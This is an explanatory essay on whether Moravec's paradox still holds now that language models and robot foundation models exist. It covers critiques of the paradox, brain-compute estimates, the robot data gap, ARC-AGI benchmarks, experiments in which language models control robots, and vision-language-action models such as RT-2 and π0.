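# Moravec's paradox after large language models and robot foundation models

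## What Moravec claimed, and the dispute over whether it is true

Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks people find hard, such as reasoning, are easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are hard for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who made the observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily show "adult level performance on intelligence tests or playing checkers", but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Roboticists use the term "sensorimotor skill" for the ability to perceive the physical world and move in it, as in walking or grasping.

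Language models and robot foundation models have reopened the subject. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and now usually images too, that answers in text or code. A robot foundation model is a large network trained on data from many robots and tasks, which engineers then adapt to new ones. Both are first trained on broad, varied data, which is called pre-training, and engineers often then train them briefly on one task, which is called fine-tuning. Language models now prove major theorems. If robots trained in much the same way still struggle to handle a dishcloth, Moravec identified a lasting difference between reasoning and physical skill, but if they are about to catch up, his claim described only the technology of the 1980s.

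Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because the older parts of the brain support it. On this account, people misjudge difficulty because they see and grasp so well that they don't notice the skill involved, while algebra feels deep because humans have barely begun to practise it.

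Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts the outline of Moravec's explanation but revises parts of it, and he admits that his account is speculative. He argues that a skill's age alone can't explain why computers find it hard, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Natural selection refines a skill only if it is both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Evolution also can't have encoded its experience directly in the brain. By Erdil's count, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, some 250,000 times as much, so genes can determine how the brain is laid out and how it learns, but not most of what it knows. He says the paradox surprises people because they call a task hard when the best performers far outdo ordinary ones, as in mathematics,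 and easy when everyone does it about equally well, which is the result of long selection.

### Record, correlation or forecast

Moravec's sentence can bear three meanings, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

Moravec's claim is mostly accurate as a description of AI in the 1980s. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran at about 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), enough for a vision program to track a white line on a mottled background. Finding solid objects in clutter took about 10,000 MIPS. Yet in 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP settled an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years, in five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer.

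Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, criticized the idea before it had a name. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983), he called it a "myth" that higher reasoning was easy to automate and recognition hard. He traced the belief to a split in the profession. Researchers on problem-solving had settled in computer science departments and researchers on pattern recognition in electrical engineering, and the problem-solvers thought the other group's tasks intellectually shallow. This explains where the belief came from, but it doesn't measure how hard either kind of task was.

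The claim is much bolder when stated as a general correlation, that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker supplied the slogan in 1994, "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard," which *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* repeats.

People also use the paradox to forecast what machines will do last. In his 1998 paper Moravec imagined a landscape of human competence that computing slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memory lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. Erdil applies the idea to the economy of the 2020s, expecting mathematics, research and software engineering to be automated early and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. *A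 theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the American labour market and uses the spread in human performance as one of four signs that a task will be easy to automate.

### How far reasoning has come

AI can now do most of the tasks that Moravec placed in the foothills of his landscape. In 2025 language models could solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, though, as Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) notes, they could not write down the answer with a pencil. By September 2026 the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems.

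On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

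AI models have done less well at ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best two models scored 65% on average. Three weeks later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard for an employee. It is odd that a model that helps to settle the most famous problem in mathematics still can't meet a small research group's standard for staff. Moravec's paradox does not predict this, since both are the sort of desk work he considered easy for machines.

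### Narayanan's critique

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had offered a reason for it in January 2026. His essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, quotes both of the passages from *Mind Children* above and criticizes the paradox as a correlation and as a forecast.

Narayanan says that testing the paradox would mean taking a sample of tasks, finding out how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotting one against the other. Nobody had done this, he says, and the first problem is choosing the sample. He argues that AI researchers who find that the paradox holds are thinking of tasks that AI researchers care about, which cover only two of the four possible combinations of human and machine difficulty. The examples in the table are his.

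| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Picking hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe, and nobody remarks on it. Picking hit songs attracts little serious work because there has been almost no progress to report. Soccer interests researchers because people show daily that it can be done, and web search interests them because it makes people more productive and companies invest in it. Anyone who looks only at tasks like soccer and web search will see a strong negative correlation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for machines, whatever the correlation across all tasks.

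The logic is right, but it shows only that the correlation could be an artefact of selection. There is also no neutral way to sample "all tasks", because people can invent endless trivial or impossible ones. A forecaster presumably wants a sample of things people do for a living or around the house, and Narayanan does not say what that would look like. *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* concludes, more modestly, that human and machine difficulty are "just not particularly aligned at all", rather than opposites.

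Two sets of measurements have since appeared, though neither was made to settle this dispute. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave the same 100 puzzles, of five kinds, to people and to three language models. They measured difficulty by the median time people took to reach a correct answer and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) each model produced while reasoning. Across all 100 puzzles, those that took people longer tended to take models fewer tokens, as Moravec's paradox would suggest, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.32 depending on the model. But within a single kind of puzzle the average correlation was positive, from 0.59 to 0.72. The reversal comes mainly from two kinds. Reaching 24 by arithmetic on four numbers was the hardest for people and the easiest for every model, while finding the shortest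 path through a maze was the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The sign of the correlation thus depends on which puzzles are included, much as Narayanan argued. However, time and tokens are different measures, and none of the puzzles required physical movement.

The other measurements come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were also hard for the agents. The share fell to 57.4% for tasks of between half an hour and two hours, and to 44.4% for shorter ones. Human and machine difficulty rise together on this test, which counts against any general rule that the two are inversely related. The shorter tasks still partly fit Moravec's claim, since the paper attributes many of the failures on them to the demands of perception and interaction. The agents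 have improved since June, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports a score of 72.6% for that model on the same test.

Narayanan also disputes the belief that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs work in closed domains with a full set of rules, like chess, but fail outside them because reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which is hard for machines according to the paradox itself. Narayanan suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without the older abilities it depends on. He concludes that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, is "still very much unsolved".

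That sentence was no longer true of mathematics by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is a research problem, and there are no set rules for where to look for a proof. The sentence holds up better for other professional work, although a score of 65% on Epoch's tasks is substantial. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried AI on tasks from his own job, it failed every one.

Narayanan himself proposed a difference that separates the two cases, which is whether answers can be checked quickly and accurately. A chess program improves by playing millions of games and learning at once who won. A program can't practise legal arguments this way, because there is no quick and accurate way to judge which ones are good. Mathematics resembles chess in this respect, since a proof-checker can accept or reject any proof, however strange, without relying on anyone's opinion. Research plans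 have no such checker. Hong and colleagues make a related complaint that AI tests often cover only work that is easy to grade. Narayanan may therefore have been wrong about how far machine reasoning would get in 2026 but right about where it would get furthest. Within desk work, the ease of checking answers predicts the pattern of progress better than Moravec's paradox does.

Narayanan's last piece of evidence is computer vision. In 1988, seeing was a standard example of what machines could not do. Around 2012, neural networks with many layers, running on graphics processors (GPUs), became dramatically better at recognising objects, and people stopped citing vision as an example. Most of the scientific ideas dated from before Moravec's book. Narayanan concludes that robotics could change just as abruptly, so the paradox gives little reason to feel reassured about jobs or safety. This is a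 fair objection to the forecast, but it weakens Moravec's argument less than it seems to. Narayanan himself says the method was delayed because it needed GPUs, and Moravec had said all along that vision needed faster computers.

### The hardware argument

Moravec's estimate begins with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and because robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Hence:

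1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, to match it. In 1998 the largest supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million before 2030.

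Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the step from retina to brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his mid-1980s calculation for the book used the same billion operations for the retina but scaled up by number of neurons, which gave 10^13, a tenth of the later figure. He checked the 1998 number against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate. He argued that this fits if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but a supposition of this kind could probably have accommodated almost any result.

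Erdil reaches a similar estimate by a different method. He multiplies 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, by 1 to 100 firings a second and gets 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second. He calls this similar to the power of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip since followed by faster ones. Moravec counted instructions on a general-purpose processor, which include comparing numbers and fetching them from memory, while Erdil counts floating-point operations, the single additions or multiplications that AI chips do in enormous batches. No exact conversion exists between these units, and the estimates agree only in order of magnitude. Still, on either count a single chip is at or near the level that Moravec thought a human brain required.

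Laboratories got the computing power about when Moravec said they would, though a $1,000 home computer does not yet have it. Capable robots did not follow. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that nearly all visible progress in AI is in work done inside a computer, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT that the public can try. The price of chips cannot be the whole reason, since a laboratory can connect one robot to as many as it can afford. The computation needed for learning cannot be the whole reason either. By Erdil's estimate, a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in its first thirty years, and leading AI systems already use more than that in training. Computing power may well be necessary for sensorimotor skill, but it cannot be sufficient. Erdil infers that the brain has better algorithms for the skills that have been evolving longest. Moravec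 had left room for another explanation. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that unconscious skill takes "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Laboratories can now buy teraops, or trillions of operations per second, but the accumulated knowledge is harder to get.

### The missing-data explanation

Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot foundation models, has argued most directly that Moravec's paradox is really a statement about "the challenges of data sparsity". Language models learn from the web, which records what people say. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because every reader can already do it and partly because nobody could put it into words. Machine vision fits the same account because its progress has relied largely on captions and labels, which people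 can write. The company's remedy is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It is trained on records of real robots at work as well as on the web.

This explanation still relies on evolution, which Physical Intelligence uses to explain why people cannot describe their own movements and so why the data are missing. But it changes the forecast, because a company can buy recordings, unlike a billion years of natural selection. Money also matters in a more ordinary way. *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* notes that fewer people work on robotics than on AI and that investors expect less from it.

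The best-known estimate of how much training data robots lack comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large model. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would get through about 13 trillion words in that time. Robots instead need video paired with the commands that moved the motors, and the largest such collection reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. People collected it in a little under a year by teleoperation, steering many robots remotely through tasks such as folding a towel, again and again. At that rate, matching the amount of data used to train language models would take 100,000 years.

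Other sources of data are of limited and uneven help. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, where success depends on friction and tiny deformations at the point of contact, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a gripper drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people using their hands, but no one can yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. If Goldberg is right, the difficulty of getting useful training data separates manipulation, which Moravec's sentence did not mention, from the "perception and mobility" that it did.

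Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, and he does not offer the 100,000 years as a date for their arrival. The figure assumes that data collection never speeds up and that a robot must learn from as many hours of data as a language model does, though a VLA starts with much of what the web can teach. An hour of reading and an hour of motor commands also may not be comparable. Collection can speed up quickly once robots do commercial work. Over four years, machines from Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the largest collection in his calculation, though nearly all of it is about parcels.

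## Language models tested on unfamiliar puzzles and in control of robots

If robots lag because they have too few recordings to learn from, then it matters how much a machine can learn from limited data. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, whatever the task. A program can beat every human Go player after practising far more than any person could, but that is little evidence of how it would cope with a game it had never seen.

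Alongside the paper, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of the public puzzles, green lines run across a black background. Black areas that the lines completely enclose turn yellow in the second grid, while areas with a gap in their border stay black. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and that closed shapes have an inside.

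People spend about 30 seconds on a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests. To measure the "residual gap" between today's systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), the foundation picks tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. When machines close the gap on one set of tasks, the foundation designs another.

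### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for about five years. Making language models larger and training them on more text barely improved their scores. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by training briefly on each puzzle's own examples before answering. The breakthrough came late that year with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which are language models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

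ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that chain several rules together and take people about five minutes. By early 2026 the leading reasoning models had nearly saturated it as well. The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this. While solving a puzzle given only as numbers, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours, so the training data probably contained a good deal of ARC material. A laboratory can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones, so that the model no longer has to learn from a handful of examples.

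ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The foundation keeps 110 of them private and designed those to differ from the public ones. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and patrols, and the player has to work out how to get through it, how combat works and where the patrols will go next.

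The foundation scores players on action efficiency, meaning how few moves they need to solve an unfamiliar game, compared with people. For each level:

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Here *a* is the number of moves the AI took and *h* is the number a fairly efficient person needed on a first attempt (the third-best, if five people finished the level). If the person needed 10 moves and the AI took 20, the AI scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 0.25, or 25%, for that level. With 100 moves it would score 1%. Squaring the ratio penalizes players that try things at random until something works. The cap keeps an unusual shortcut on one level from distorting the whole score. The foundation's text sets the maximum score for a level at 115%, but its equation squares the cap, which gives about 132%.

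Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An AI that matched people on the first four levels but took twice as many moves as they did on the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 75%. A player's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it has finished.

At the launch in March, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, at human pace, would have scored 6.7%.

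By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main results, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to a language model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. With the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098. With OpenAI's harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817. Even at the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, compared with 35.2% with the standard one. Much of its shortfall under the standard harness was therefore due to lost memory rather than missing ability.

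In OpenAI's harness at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. Once a leading model has inferred how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games.

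The scoring ignores cost. Astra's best run on the private set of 55 games cost about $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they solved. The scoring also ignores thinking time, since it counts only moves within the game and a model can reason for any length of time between them.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. Calling the games "easy for people" is also arguably generous, because ten people tried each game and ARC Prize accepted it if at least two of them solved every level.

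The ARC scores are weak evidence for or against Moravec's paradox. The foundation chose tasks for the gap between human and AI performance, which is the selection Narayanan warned about, so the low scores in March are a poor guide to tasks in general. The games also involve no physical movement, so they can't test a one-year-old's skills. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts because, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. They had some evidence that perception was not the obstacle. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness built by Duke University researchers, so it could evidently read the screen. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC-AGI-3 exposed a weakness in working out unfamiliar rules, and that weakness largely disappeared in about six months.

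### Connecting a model to a robot

In July 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risky capabilities, published the broadest set of experiments on language models controlling robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve general-purpose models, mostly in simulation, on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They found that a model's success depended as much on how it was connected to the robot as on the model itself. Some connections use a policy, a learned rule for choosing the robot's next movement from what the robot senses.

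| Connection | What the language model does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every motor force or every movement of the gripper | Arm tasks rarely succeeded; one model balanced the four-legged robot but could not stand it up |
| Code | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training | Designs and trains a new policy by trial and error | Usually worse than code on simple tasks, but improving |
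| Supervision | Gives orders to a ready-made policy, or corrects its proposed movements | Simple navigation worked, and arm tasks succeeded far more often than under direct control |

The arm tasks were simple kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove. Under direct control, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then output seven numbers that set the gripper's next movement. Models fully completed between 0 and 5.5% of their attempts. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed about 11 of 200. Newer models got further than older ones before failing, and were more likely to reach, touch and grasp the right object.

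The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that they could move around the gripper camera's view to find out what object lay under it and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, or from 3 attempts in 50 to 16. Depth maps and labelled outlines of objects made little difference, though they contain much the same information. For the four-legged robot, the equivalent aid was a compass. It seems that the models could recognise a plate but couldn't judge exactly where it was in relation to the hand. This is a failure of perception in Moravec's sense, and a fairly narrow one, since a single distance reading corrected much of it.

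No model ever got the humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by direct control, by writing code or by training a policy. Newer models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

The researchers also tested each language model as a supervisor of MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement of the arm. The language model could accept, edit or replace each proposal. On the 40 standard tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview was the strongest model in most of the other tests, but it did worse on these tasks than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. The researchers also created three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all alone, and with Mythos Preview supervising, a significant share of attempts succeeded.

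Experience helped only to a limited extent. In one test, the model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write out all the robot's movements in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after seeing one practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, even after seeing twenty practice runs. This is a poor result by Chollet's definition, though both models are a generation older than the one that mastered his games.

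The team also had various models try to walk a real four-legged robot once around its office corridors. All of them failed, mostly because they lost track of where the robot was or whether it had already turned. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised a small trash can, concluded that it was safely to the left, and walked the robot straight into it, dragging the can along for a couple of metres. Butter-Bench (2025), an earlier test from the company Andon Labs, found similar trouble with spatial reasoning. Language models directed a wheeled robot through steps of an office delivery task, and the best scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

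### The speed gap

Legged robots have to correct their balance constantly. Berman and colleagues put the requirement for real-time control at about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Language models that answered without extended reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4 a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The gap is therefore:

83 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 208, and 83 ÷ 0.2 = 415.

The models were 200 to 400 times too slow. With high reasoning settings, the newer Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds per decision, which widens the gap further.

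A legged robot can fall while it waits for a language model to choose its next command, so the researchers paused the simulation during each choice. The humanoid still failed under direct control when the models had all the time they needed, so faster chips alone would not have prevented those failures. Speed matters less when a language model produces a program or a policy, which then runs quickly on its own. It also matters less for an arm on a fixed base, which doesn't fall over while it waits, and the researchers did not pause the simulation for the arm.

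### The autumn of 2026

These results were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and within weeks people had used it to make robot arms slice cucumbers and paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Language models had usually given a robot general instructions and left a specialised model to work out the movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that Astra seems good at choosing the gripper's exact positions itself. It briefly ranked first on a robot-control test called RoboDojo, ahead of models built for robot control, but it still paused for seconds before each movement. "Currently it's not very useful," the Yale doctoral student Haoxiang You told Williams, though he added that it had shocked people in the field. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that such models would take over robotics, because they react too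 slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on the robot itself.

Demonstrations of this kind can be hand-picked, so repeated trials are stronger evidence. The robotics company XDOF tests models on a real two-armed robot, using 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) gives the earlier Astra model's average success rate as 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2%. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks that no AI had completed on this test before. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

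This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Goldberg's data gap. If Astra acquired this skill mainly from text, images and practice at using computers, then a robot needs far fewer hours of motor recordings than a language model needs of reading. Still, the robot fails more than half the time, with a success rate of 41%.

In October, the simulated test RoboColiseum compared four language models with policies made specifically for robots. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the language models did far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it failed to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted the pot steadily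 with both hands. This fits Physical Intelligence's argument, because people seldom write down how to pick up a pot, and it also suggests that a sentence can supply some of the missing knowledge.

In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten whole-body household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised a task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

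The results across tasks seem mostly to fit Moravec's paradox. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano or adding a number on an abacus, tasks in which the robot has to work out an answer and then press or slide something small. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-6.2 Astra also never failed at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Rigid parts in predictable places may be easier to handle than a heap of clothes.

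The 61 successes came from a different kind of test than Anthropic's in July, when no model could get the same type of robot to its feet. Anthropic's models had to raise a collapsed robot, while Artificial Analysis scored errands and allowed practice beforehand. Every model in the November test walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but how much that proves depends on what kept the robot upright. Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling a humanoid", which could mean that they worked out each step and correction or that they sent commands to a ready-made walking controller. Only the first would mean that language models had overcome the July failure.

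Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks the share of tasks in five robot-control benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the three months to November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 drove much of the recent gain, and language models now hold the top two places in the company's index, above every system designed to control robots. Playground also finds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published at MIT, adds that language models may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone.

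## Robots trained on robot data: laboratory experiments

Most of the specialised robot models that GPT-6.2 Astra has overtaken on some tests follow the design of RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in July 2023. Before then, robots that used a large language model typically relied on a separate, smaller program to produce their movements, and that program did not benefit from what the large model had learned on the web. For RT-2, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed the smaller program and trained the large model to produce the movements itself. They called the result a vision-language-action model.

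The researchers represented movements as text. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and it outputs eight whole numbers. The first indicates whether the task is finished. Three give the distance to shift the gripper along each axis, three give its rotation, and the last sets how far it opens. The researchers divided the range of each movement into 256 equal steps, so 256 tokens from the model's existing vocabulary could represent every step. The robot moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model outputs another set of numbers. Lee (2026) reports in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that a single task can take dozens of rounds.

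The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen. Over 17 months, people steered them through more than 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking up cans and opening drawers. The researchers mixed these recordings with the images and text the model had originally learned from, because a model trained only on robot data at this stage tended to forget some of what it knew.

Researchers compared RT-2 with several other systems in about 6,000 trials. One was its predecessor, RT-1, which learned from the same robot data but did not build on a large web-trained model. On tasks from the training data, the two did about equally well. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often. On instructions that called for knowledge missing from the robot data, such as "move apple to 3" or "move the coke can to the person with glasses", its best version succeeded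 more than three times as often. Size alone does not seem to explain these gains. RT-2 had up to 55 billion parameters against RT-1's 35 million, but a 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch, without the web pre-training, did very badly.

RT-2 learned from web data what to act on, but it learned no new movements from that data. It could identify a rock as a usable hammer, but it could pick the rock up only because operators had shown it how to pick things up. Brohan and colleagues state this limit, which remained two years later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives that model an average progress score of 0.83 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different, and 0.54 on "action generalization", which tests whether a robot can adapt its movements. The missing-data explanation predicts this pattern.

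### Continuous movement

The largest version of RT-2 ran in a data centre and issued commands one to three times a second. That is enough to move a can across a counter, but a robot folding a shirt needs a smoother stream of commands. Physical Intelligence, founded by several former Google roboticists, got around this limit in October 2024 with π0, its first model.

Instead of one movement at a time, π0 generates a short sequence of up to 50, enough for about a second of motion. It does so by a method called flow matching. In training, the software blends each recorded sequence of movements with random noise:

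blend = *t* × recorded movements + (1 − *t*) × noise

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The network receives the blend, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. To act, it starts with fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. This produces a smooth sequence of continuous values, with no rounding to 256 levels.

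The drawback is that the robot briefly acts on an outdated image. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence described a system that keeps large models precise despite such delays. The company also released π0-FAST, a variant that still uses tokens but encodes movements more compactly, and reported that this encoding made training five times faster.

The April 2025 model π0.5 could clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in, and a version of π0.6 improved from its own practice as well as from demonstrations. In March 2026 the company added a memory for tasks that last longer than ten minutes.

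### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of 15 household challenges, with a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five events. He demonstrated the tasks himself in a silver bodysuit. He thought robots that danced or played sports were a distraction from the ones people want, which do laundry and cook. He expected robots to manage some bronze tasks within a month or two, and the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half.

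Physical Intelligence had done most of the tasks by 22 December. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* puts the total at 11 of 15. The company describes ten done within the rules, so the eleventh is presumably peeling an orange, which its robot did with a tool, against Holson's rules.

| Event | Completed within the rules | Why the gold task failed |
|---|---|---|
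| Doors | Going through a self-closing door (gold) | |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out (silver); folding an inside-out T-shirt (bronze) | The gripper was too wide for the sleeve of a dress shirt |
| Tools | Using a key (gold); making a peanut butter sandwich (silver); cleaning a window (bronze) | |
| Fingertips | Using a dog poop bag (silver) | The gripper could not peel an orange unaided |
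| Wet and slippery | Washing a greasy pan (gold); cleaning peanut butter off the fingers (silver); wiping a counter (bronze) | |

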